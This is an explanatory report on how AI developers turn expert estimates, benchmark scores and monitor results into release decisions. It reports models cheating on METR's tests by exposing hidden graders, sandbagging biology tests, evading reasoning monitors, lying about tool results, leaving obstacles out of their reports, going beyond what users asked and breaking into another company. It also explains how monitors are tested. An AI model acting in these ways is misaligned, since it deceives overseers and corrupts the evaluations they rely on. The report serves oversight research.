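Experts then give a best guess and an interval for how each factor would change if criminals had an AI model with a given benchmark score. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each factor from a distribution fitted to one expert's answers, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times for every expert. The result is a range of possible harm instead of a single figure.

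Small disagreements between experts become large ones when the factors multiply. Suppose attacks cause $50 million of damage a year without AI. An expert who thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 20% expects about $104 million. One who thinks it doubles each factor expects $800 million. Their average is $452 million, which would be under a limit of $500 million even though one expert expects far more. The simulation keeps the experts' answers separate, so a developer can see this disagreement.

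*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. For one of them, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more about AI models that could solve harder benchmark tasks. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, whose mistaken release could do the most harm.

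According to the models, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected harm from seven of the nine kinds of attack. With only nine experts, one unusual answer can change the average considerably. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

Others have adopted the formula before they have experts' estimates to put into it. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values themselves. They say a mature version would use estimates from the IDEA protocol, records of real attacks and audited tests of safeguards. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any numerical limit, and a careful method for combining experts' opinions doesn't help much when the experts have so little to base them on.

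### Whether the order of the tasks anchors the experts

An earlier study by Murray and others used the IDEA protocol to interpret scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks. According to Lorenz and Fritz, who repeated the study with language models, the researchers told the experts that an attacker without AI has a 25% chance of developing working malware. The experts then looked at a task, assumed it was the hardest that an AI model could solve, and estimated the attacker's chance of success with that model's help. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, with their earlier answers as context.

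Experts could anchor on both the 25% and the earlier answers. An expert who adds 5 percentage points for each harder task will reach 50% at the fifth, whatever the task involves. The estimates would then rise smoothly with the benchmark score, even if the expert had no idea how much the skill being tested helps an attacker.

The sequence also helps experts to be consistent. If one model can do everything another can and more, it should not get a lower estimate of risk. A researcher could test how much the order matters by giving some experts the hardest task first, or by giving each expert only one task. Nine experts would be too few for this comparison, since each group would have only four or five people and their estimates already vary widely.

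The official baseline needs the same scrutiny. If the true chance without AI is 5%, experts who start from an official figure of 25% may overestimate the total risk but still be right about how much AI adds. A developer that releases a model only if the total risk is below a limit would then be too cautious, while one that considers only the increase might make the right decision. Asking some experts to estimate the baseline before they see the official figure would show how much they rely on it.

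### How well calibrated the experts are

Estimates of AI risk are hard to check because there is little data on harm directly linked to AI. One failed attack doesn't show that an expert was wrong to give the attacker a 40% chance of success. The nine experts on cyberattacks also varied greatly in how confident they were that they could judge their own uncertainty.

One partial remedy is to ask the experts questions in the same field whose answers are known. If an expert gives 90% intervals for 20 such quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 12 do, her intervals are too narrow, and the developer should widen the ones she gives for AI risk or give her estimates less weight.

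This works much less well for very small probabilities. A researcher would need about 300 independent forecasts of 1%, with none coming true, to be 95% confident that events an expert considers 1% likely happen no more than 1% of the time. Adding an answer of "under 1%" to Anthropic's survey would show more clearly what staff believed, but the company would still have to find out whether events they consider that unlikely are in fact that rare.

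### Language models in place of experts

Language models can produce as many estimates as an expert panel in far less time. Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of such estimates by asking simulated experts, each with a different professional background, to predict how often an AI agent would succeed on a cybersecurity benchmark, given other agents' results. These success rates were known, unlike the risk of a real attack, so the predictions could be checked.

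Predictions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points across three benchmarks. Predicting the average of the other agents would have given errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions were little better than noise, so the simulated experts were relying on prior information about the systems. Part of this may be the general information that some AI models are better than others.

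An average error of 5 points is small for success rates that can range from 0% to 100%, but it is more than twice a release threshold of 2%. The simulated experts' ranges of plausible values contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals.

The researchers also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts, two on cyberattacks and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most questions. In a study of ransomware, the two panels' estimates differed systematically until the researchers traced the difference to an ambiguous question and reworded it. Like some of the Anthropic staff, the two panels may have been answering different questions. Language models make such problems easier to find because researchers can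 easily change the wording and ask again.

Language models that agree with human experts may still be wrong, since both may rely on the same published evidence. Murray and colleagues found that language models often predicted a smaller effect of AI than human experts did, and that the gap in total risk grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The language models' estimates were also less uncertain. Replacing the human panel would therefore have lowered the estimated risk and made it look more precise. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, but a developer that switched from human experts to language models could move a model below its release threshold without learning anything new about it.

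Lorenz and Fritz also found that, on one benchmark, predicted success rates were furthest from actual ones when an agent was better than every agent in the evidence. The simulated experts had to extrapolate in that case, as any panel must when a developer asks about its most capable model so far.

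## Release decisions at frontier AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several decisions in 2025 and 2026 in which people had to interpret test results, correct them or set them aside. In one case, the company later called its decision a mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

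OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released the update. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. OpenAI's experts also talked to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. Staff discussed whether these impressions alone were enough reason to hold the update back, and decided to release it.

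The testers had given OpenAI a reason to override the scores and be more cautious, but it went ahead with the release. Two days of monitoring after the release made the fault clear, and OpenAI now describes the release as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had partly trained the update on. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test whether it is helping people or flattering them. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of the training, so they deserved more weight than OpenAI gave them.

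OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is people's impressions and the A/B results look good. Previously, the tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Whether the new policy is a good one depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI's account does not include. If one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, an objection raises the probability that an update is bad from 10% to 47%. If they instead object to 60% of the good ones, the probability rises only to 13%. If a bad release is five times as harmful as a needless hold, OpenAI should hold any update with more than about a 17% chance of being bad, so it should hold the update in the first case and release it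 in the second.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's main score depended almost entirely on one rule for counting results. This score, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

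METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

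| How METR counts a cheating run | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same for each. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solves it honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Depending on the scoring rule, its time horizon is below, at or above 16 hours. The differences grow when the estimate exceeds the longest tasks in the test, because no results at those lengths limit it. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative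 long tasks, which is why that interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The best way to score runs in which a model cheats depends on what the developer wants to measure. Stealing an answer shows little about a model's ability to do research, where nobody has the answer yet. But the usual rule of counting these runs as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if cheating had been harder. If the developer wants to measure how well a model can get around restrictions, a cheating run demonstrates that ability.

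METR followed good practice by applying its usual rule and also publishing the alternatives. It considered none of the three figures robust, so it used other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. People had therefore replaced the score with their own judgment. Relying on the trend is reasonable for most models, but it works worst for models that break the trend, which developers most need to catch.

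OpenAI released the model in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places it below the lower of the company's two thresholds for self-improvement. METR does not say in its post whether its estimates influenced that decision. Experience since the release could contradict the 11.3-hour figure, for example if users found that the model reliably finished week-long projects on its own, but it cannot settle how to score answers the model obtained by cheating.

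Some critics would prefer a fixed limit to this kind of judgment. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached Critical, and that it has not defined how to measure one sign of Critical in its framework, AI progress becoming five times faster for several months. The essay proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months (about 350 hours of full-time work), with an independent body doing the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below that limit under METR's usual rule and possibly above it if cheating counted as success, so the decision would still depend on a person's choice of counting rule.

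### Precautionary classifications

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as High risk without having shown that it has the relevant capability. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In July, OpenAI announced that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The three were the flagship, a cheaper model and a faster one, and the wording doesn't make clear whether each had reached the threshold.

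Reviewers who adjust an automated safety score need less evidence to add safeguards than to hold a model back, because safeguards are usually less burdensome than a delay. It is also hard to check afterwards whether the added safeguards were necessary, since little harm could mean either that they worked or that the model never needed them.

OpenAI said that expert assessments as well as test results led to the August 2026 precautions over Astra's hacking ability. In September the company decided that the model met the Critical threshold and released it as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described as its first model to reach that threshold. The classification determined which safeguards the model needed but did not prevent its release.

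OpenAI could not have made this decision from test scores alone. It classifies a model as Critical if the model can find unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. People have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which attacks count as new. OpenAI mentions expert assessments alongside the tests but does not explain whether the experts agreed with the scores or went beyond them. The September finding supports the August precaution but does not independently confirm it, because it came from further testing by the same company.

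In June 2026, Anthropic faced a similar question about Claude Fable 5 and reached the opposite conclusion, that the model did not cross its threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons. The company said this judgment was much less clear than before. As in its survey of staff about Opus 4.6, a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of that change, and the conclusion would be more useful with a probability.

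### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised, or at telling them what work it had done. Jain also said that a model that is careful about its scope may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

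The statement includes no score and does not explain where the "bar" was. OpenAI may have set a limit in advance and found that the model failed it, in which case staff followed the score. Or the model may have passed its tests, but staff were still worried and overrode the score out of caution. Several scores may also have conflicted, so that someone had to decide which mattered more. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which fits all three explanations.

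OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, about seven weeks after that announcement. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day, and thezvi quotes the card's main findings. OpenAI classified both models as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It classified only Astra as High in AI self-improvement, and Astra was the first model at that level that it had released to the public.

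The self-improvement assessment used five tests in two stages. In the first stage, the models had to work out why OpenAI's experiments had failed and write faster code for one of the company's chips. In the second, they had to train a small language model more quickly, improve an existing model through further training, and build models that could compete with entries in machine-learning competitions. According to thezvi, Astra and Sol differed substantially on several tests but barely differed on OpenAI's overall capability index. Someone therefore had to choose which results to rely on. OpenAI wrote that it had based the classifications on its assessment as a whole, so it is unclear whether Astra was classified as High on its scores alone or because people adjusted the result.

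On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model scored slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the High threshold and slightly better overall at the Critical threshold. Outside testers also disagreed about its abilities. In biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the model among the most capable available, but the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

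Thezvi's best explanation for the biology results is that the model recognised the tests and sandbagged, performing worse than it could have. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. But different tests measure different skills, so the results may have another explanation. If the model did sandbag, the low scores should be adjusted upwards. OpenAI kept the biology classification at High and, as a precaution, began preparing for models that reach Critical.

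OpenAI found that both new models were easier to trick into answering dangerous requests than their predecessors were, so staff also changed which high-risk requests the models themselves refuse. Like the other safeguards, this change makes GPT-6.2 Astra's record in public use a weaker check on the original scores.

The successor also seems to share some of the weaknesses for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, which resembles Jain's second reason. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a late-November review on the blog thezvi, criticizes Astra for often going beyond what users had asked for, which resembles the first. The review reflects one blogger's impression and his reading of mostly negative feedback from others. The problems may still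 be milder than they were in GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard for release. Scores for both models on the same tests would help to settle this, but OpenAI's summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, not with the withheld model.

### Why these cases cannot show that adjustment works

The record over these six decisions isn't perfect, and for most of them nobody can tell whether the people involved were right. Even six correct decisions would prove little, because a company with that record could still be wrong as often as 39% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

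The companies also choose which decisions to explain. OpenAI wrote about the GPT-4o testers because the update failed in front of hundreds of millions of users. Suppose that testers object to half of all updates at random and that one update in ten fails. Of every 100 updates, testers will have objected to about 5 of the 10 that fail. If the company publishes detailed accounts only of its failures, about half of those accounts will describe a warning that managers ignored, even though the objections don't predict which updates fail. The roughly 45 objections to updates that turned out well will never become public. OpenAI criticises itself candidly in the GPT-4o account, but the account can't show that testers are usually right.

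Selective labels affect these cases too. Nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use, or how much harm GPT-6 Astra would have caused with weaker safeguards. The bail researchers could estimate missing outcomes from thousands of similar cases, but OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was a single case.

Mistakes in release decisions come to light mainly when a company releases a model, so the known errors will tend to be ones in which people were too lenient. A developer that learned only from those errors would keep becoming more cautious, whether or not its earlier decisions had been too lenient on the whole. Even after a release, some faults are harder to find than others. Flattery was so common in the GPT-4o update that it took only days to find, but rarer faults could go unnoticed for much longer.

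### What the embedded assessors may examine and publish

Outsiders with access to a developer's records could fill some of these gaps. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire provide OpenAI's embedded assessors under agreements announced on 16 November 2026. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the arrangement to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies accepted independent assessment of their safety controls.

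Each organisation has a different task, as thezvi describes from the published terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits and next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | A second, broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
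| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

Apollo's terms cover publication in the most detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a point.

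The rule about conversations limits the study of adjustments much as the lack of access to internal messages does. Apollo could learn in an interview that a senior researcher had persuaded a committee not to follow the scores, and still be unable to report it.

The terms of METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol relied on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

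Critics mainly complain that the new access falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. He had been the technical contact for outside investigators after OpenAI's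 agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong or overconfident. Even with access, outside assessors may therefore need to check and correct the judgments of the AI agents they use.

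Thezvi's objection applies most directly to release decisions. None of the four initial assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. An assessor could find that a test misses dangerous behaviour without learning what staff did with the test's score. The closest plan to such a check is a second assessment by Transluce, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model.

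## Checking adjustments after release and with planted cases

A developer can check some adjustments without outside assessors. After a release, it can count how often the model misbehaves in public use and see whether the human adjustments brought the forecast closer to that count. For behaviours too rare to count, it can plant cases with known answers among the real ones and measure how many its reviewers find.

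### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has compared forecasts with counts made after release, but only for automated forecasts that nobody had adjusted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model replace the old model's reply. An automated judge then labels the new replies. If it flags some behaviour in 12 of every 100,000 replies, the researchers forecast the same rate for the released model.

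A model is less likely to detect that it is being tested from real conversations than from ordinary tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, classified at least 98.9% of the ordinary test material as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The advantage may be smaller for newer models doing more complicated work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation of coding tasks in which Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

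The main trial of the method covered 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, from hateful content to claiming to have finished a task. The researchers registered their forecasts in March 2026, before the release. In April they improved the simulation and registered final forecasts, after the release but before they looked at what had happened in about 700,000 conversations from the model's second and third weeks of use. They also applied the method in hindsight to earlier models.

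### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use hard prompts that earlier models had handled badly, got 7 right (54%). Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe answer to any test prompt, so the tests predicted no change. The gap narrows when smaller changes are included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests right in 16.

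The simulation had more difficulty beating the assumption that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, its estimate was closer to the rate after release than the previous model's rate was for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and it was no better overall (p = 0.66). It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before the release which rates will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works best.

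| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had made up | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were good, because some behaviours are always far more common than others and even a poor forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

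The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. That forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. OpenAI acknowledges that large errors like this make the method less trustworthy for release decisions, because a developer can't tell whether an alarming forecast reflects a real problem or is an artefact.

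To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the observed rates, but the replayed rates often differed, so much of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A reviewer who knew that the simulated tools were unrealistic would therefore have had a good reason to raise the forecast for calculator hacking.

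### The observed rates are also an automated judge's labels

The same judge, a version of GPT-5, labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones, and no human read the 700,000 conversations. The trial therefore shows how well the researchers predicted the judge's labels. If the judge makes the same errors before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are far from the true rate.

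Scoring adjustments against the judge's count after release could penalise a reviewer for being right. Suppose the judge flags 40 replies in 100,000 both before and after release, but 30 of the 40 are false alarms. A reviewer notices this and lowers the forecast from 40 to 10, which is the true rate. Her adjustment looks like a bad mistake when measured against the judge's 40.

The developer can avoid this by having people label a sample of conversations from after the release and using those labels to correct the observed rate for the judge's errors. The labelers shouldn't see the reviewer's forecast or the judge's labels. If the developer can't afford the labels, it should ask the reviewer to forecast what the judge will flag, and record her estimate of the true rate separately.

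### Scoring one adjustment

Suppose a reviewer sees the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking. She knows that the simulated browser is unreliable and that the previous model did this 11 times per 100,000, so she raises the forecast to 10. Once the developer has observed 100,000 replies, it can score her adjustment in two ways.

One is forecast value added, the reduction in error. The other is log loss, which measures how surprising the outcome was under a forecast. For a forecast rate p and K events in N replies, it is

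log loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)].

A lower log loss is better. For small rates, the improvement from changing a forecast from p to q is approximately

K × ln(q/p) − N × (q − p).

In this example, she gains 1.77 for each event, because each one supports the higher forecast, and loses a fixed 8.3 for predicting more events.

| | If 35 events follow | If 2 events follow |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the original forecast | 33.3 | 0.3 |
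| Error of the adjusted forecast | 25 | 8 |
| Forecast value added | +8.3 | −7.7 |
| Improvement in log loss | +54 | −5 |

Measured by forecast value added, she gains about as much when she is right as she loses when she is wrong. Measured by log loss, she gains more than ten times as much as she loses, because 35 events would be almost impossible at the original rate of 1.7, while 2 events are only unlikely at her rate of 10. Her adjustment improves log loss if there are five or more events.

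Neither measure says how harmful the behaviour is, or whether the adjustment moved the forecast across the release threshold.

If the developer retrains the model because of the reviewer's higher forecast, it could keep the original version and replay post-release conversations with it to see whether the reviewer was right. It could do the same with a model it never released, which would partly fill the gap left by selective labels. The replay would still have the simulation's faults and would miss any harm that depends on what users do with the replies.

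### Why one release is not enough

A large gain on one behaviour shows that one adjustment was good, but the reviewer may have been lucky. Suppose her adjustments improve the forecast 70% of the time. The developer would need about 40 independent adjustments for an 80% chance of distinguishing her from someone whose adjustments improve it half the time. If she adjusts 5 of 20 forecasts at each release, collecting 40 adjustments would take eight releases. The four GPT-5 models in OpenAI's study came out over about seven months, so eight releases would take well over a year at that pace.

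Adjustments at the same release aren't fully independent either. If the simulated browser is faulty, several forecasts may be too low for the same reason, and a reviewer who raises them all will be right or wrong about them together. Events can also cluster, for instance when one user keeps sending the same request. The log-loss formula treats every reply as independent, so it overstates the evidence from 35 events if most of them came from a few people.

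A total over many behaviours can depend on a few common ones. In the GPT-5.4 trial, the simulation predicted worse than assuming no change, by 65 units of log loss per 100,000 replies. Made-up facts added 100 units to this gap and calculator hacking added 57, while lying about tools subtracted 97. Extremism, which occurred fewer than 5 times per 100,000 replies, changed the total by about 1. A developer that cares more about extremism than about calculator hacking should weight the behaviours by their harm, and choose the weights before seeing the results.

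The total is also sensitive to clerical mistakes. Williams and colleagues first recorded the previous model's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. With that error, the simulation appeared to do better on average than assuming no change. Correcting this one number reversed the result, though the difference was not statistically significant either way.

Rates also change for reasons unrelated to the model. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than between successive models, perhaps because the company changed the model's standing instructions or users asked about different things. A reviewer can get credit for such a change without having foreseen it, so the developer should fix the measurement dates in advance, as OpenAI did.

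### Behaviours too rare to appear

The same adjustment is harder to check when the rates are a hundred times lower, such as when a reviewer raises a forecast from 0.017 to 0.1 events per 100,000 replies. Even if she is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 replies will contain no events. In that case, her log loss is 0.08 worse than if she had left the forecast alone. If there is one event, it is 1.69 better. Log loss is fair on average, but a single result is almost no evidence of how good her adjustments are.

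With the larger rates, one sample of 100,000 replies would usually have shown which forecast was right. The wrong forecast would have had only a 3% chance of looking better, whichever of the two was true. To do as well with the smaller rates, the developer would need 100 such forecasts or a sample of 10 million replies. OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 7% chance of appearing in a sample of 700,000.

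OpenAI also runs an automated audit that looks through the simulated replies for new kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to forecast. It found that the audit would have exposed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. For the real conversations with GPT-5.4, the researchers calculated that an audit would catch any new behaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. That figure assumes that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for this assumption comes from one fairly common behaviour.

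Some failures appear only when people use a model for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use inside the company revealed failures that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring access. A developer could also check adjustments at this stage, before public release. But far fewer people use a model internally, so the rarest behaviours would be even less likely to appear.

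### Threat images at airports

Airports have a similar problem, because security officers inspect huge numbers of bags and almost never see a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the method is meant to make officers better at detecting threats. Airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many, and many countries require it.

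The system records where it inserts each false threat, so it can calculate an officer's detection rate without waiting for a real threat. If an officer finds 34 of 40, her rate is 85%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 94%. She would have to find all of about 60 false threats to show that she misses fewer than 5%.

An AI developer could hide planted cases among the transcripts its reviewers read. Some could be real transcripts whose labels specialists have already settled. For behaviours that have never occurred, the developer could produce transcripts by training a model to misbehave in that way, or by altering a model as researchers do to estimate the rates of very rare behaviours. A specialist would still have to check each transcript, because a model trained to misbehave will sometimes behave well.

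The detection rate also helps reviewers interpret a check that finds nothing. Suppose a reviewer who found 34 of 40 planted cases reads 3,000 unflagged transcripts and reports no dangerous ones. The upper limit on the dangerous share is then 0.12%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect reviewer.

The developer should also plant harmless transcripts that the judge wrongly flagged and measure how often the reviewer removes the flag. If all the planted cases were dangerous, the developer would measure her sensitivity but not her specificity, and a reviewer who flags everything would catch every case.

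Planted cases test the whole process only if the developer adds them before the automated scoring. At OpenAI, an automated monitor rates the severity of coding transcripts from 0 to 4, and people mainly read those rated 3 or 4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how the monitor would treat new kinds of misbehaviour. Staff removed a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and had it score cases of that kind. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. If 45% of new cases reach a reviewer and she finds 85% of those, the whole process catches 38%. Cases planted directly in her pile would measure only her 85% detection rate. OpenAI was developing ways to send people unusual cases rated 1 or 2 as well.

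### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

Threat images sometimes have visible flaws. Riz à Porta and colleagues had officers rate a representative sample of images for these, because unrealistic images could make the system less effective. If officers can recognise a false threat by a flaw in the image, their detection rate will be higher than it would be for real weapons.

OpenAI's results for its monitor suggest that the same thing could happen with AI transcripts:

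| Test cases | Share that the monitor caught at severity 3 or above |
|---|---|
| First set of sabotage tests | 100% |
| Second set of sabotage tests | 99.1% |
| 21 real transcripts that staff had rated severity 3 | 97.6% |
| 63 transcripts that staff had rated borderline severity 3 | 69% |

The clear real cases were almost as easy to detect as the tests, but the borderline ones were much harder. Planted cases that are all blatant would therefore give too high a detection rate. The figure for the real transcripts is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each but had only 21 of them. Even a perfect result would be consistent with a true sensitivity of 87%. OpenAI doesn't explain how staff found these transcripts. If an earlier version of the monitor had flagged them, the test would leave out the kinds of misbehaviour that monitors miss.

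The developer can test whether planted transcripts look real by showing people one real and one planted transcript and asking which is which. If people do no better than chance, the planted transcripts pass. OpenAI has a language model make a similar comparison when it simulates coding tasks. In an early version, the language model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulation a copy of the original code, records of past tool results and other aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, very close to chance. In the later simulation with Astra, it was 42.6%.

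A transcript can pass this test and still be too easy to detect, because the test compares its general appearance and not how well the misbehaviour is hidden. A developer might therefore report a separate detection rate for each level of subtlety, as rated by specialists. It could also instruct a model to avoid detection. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, the model seemed able to evade monitors designed to detect this. These cases are a harder test, but they show what a model can do under instruction, not what it would do by itself.

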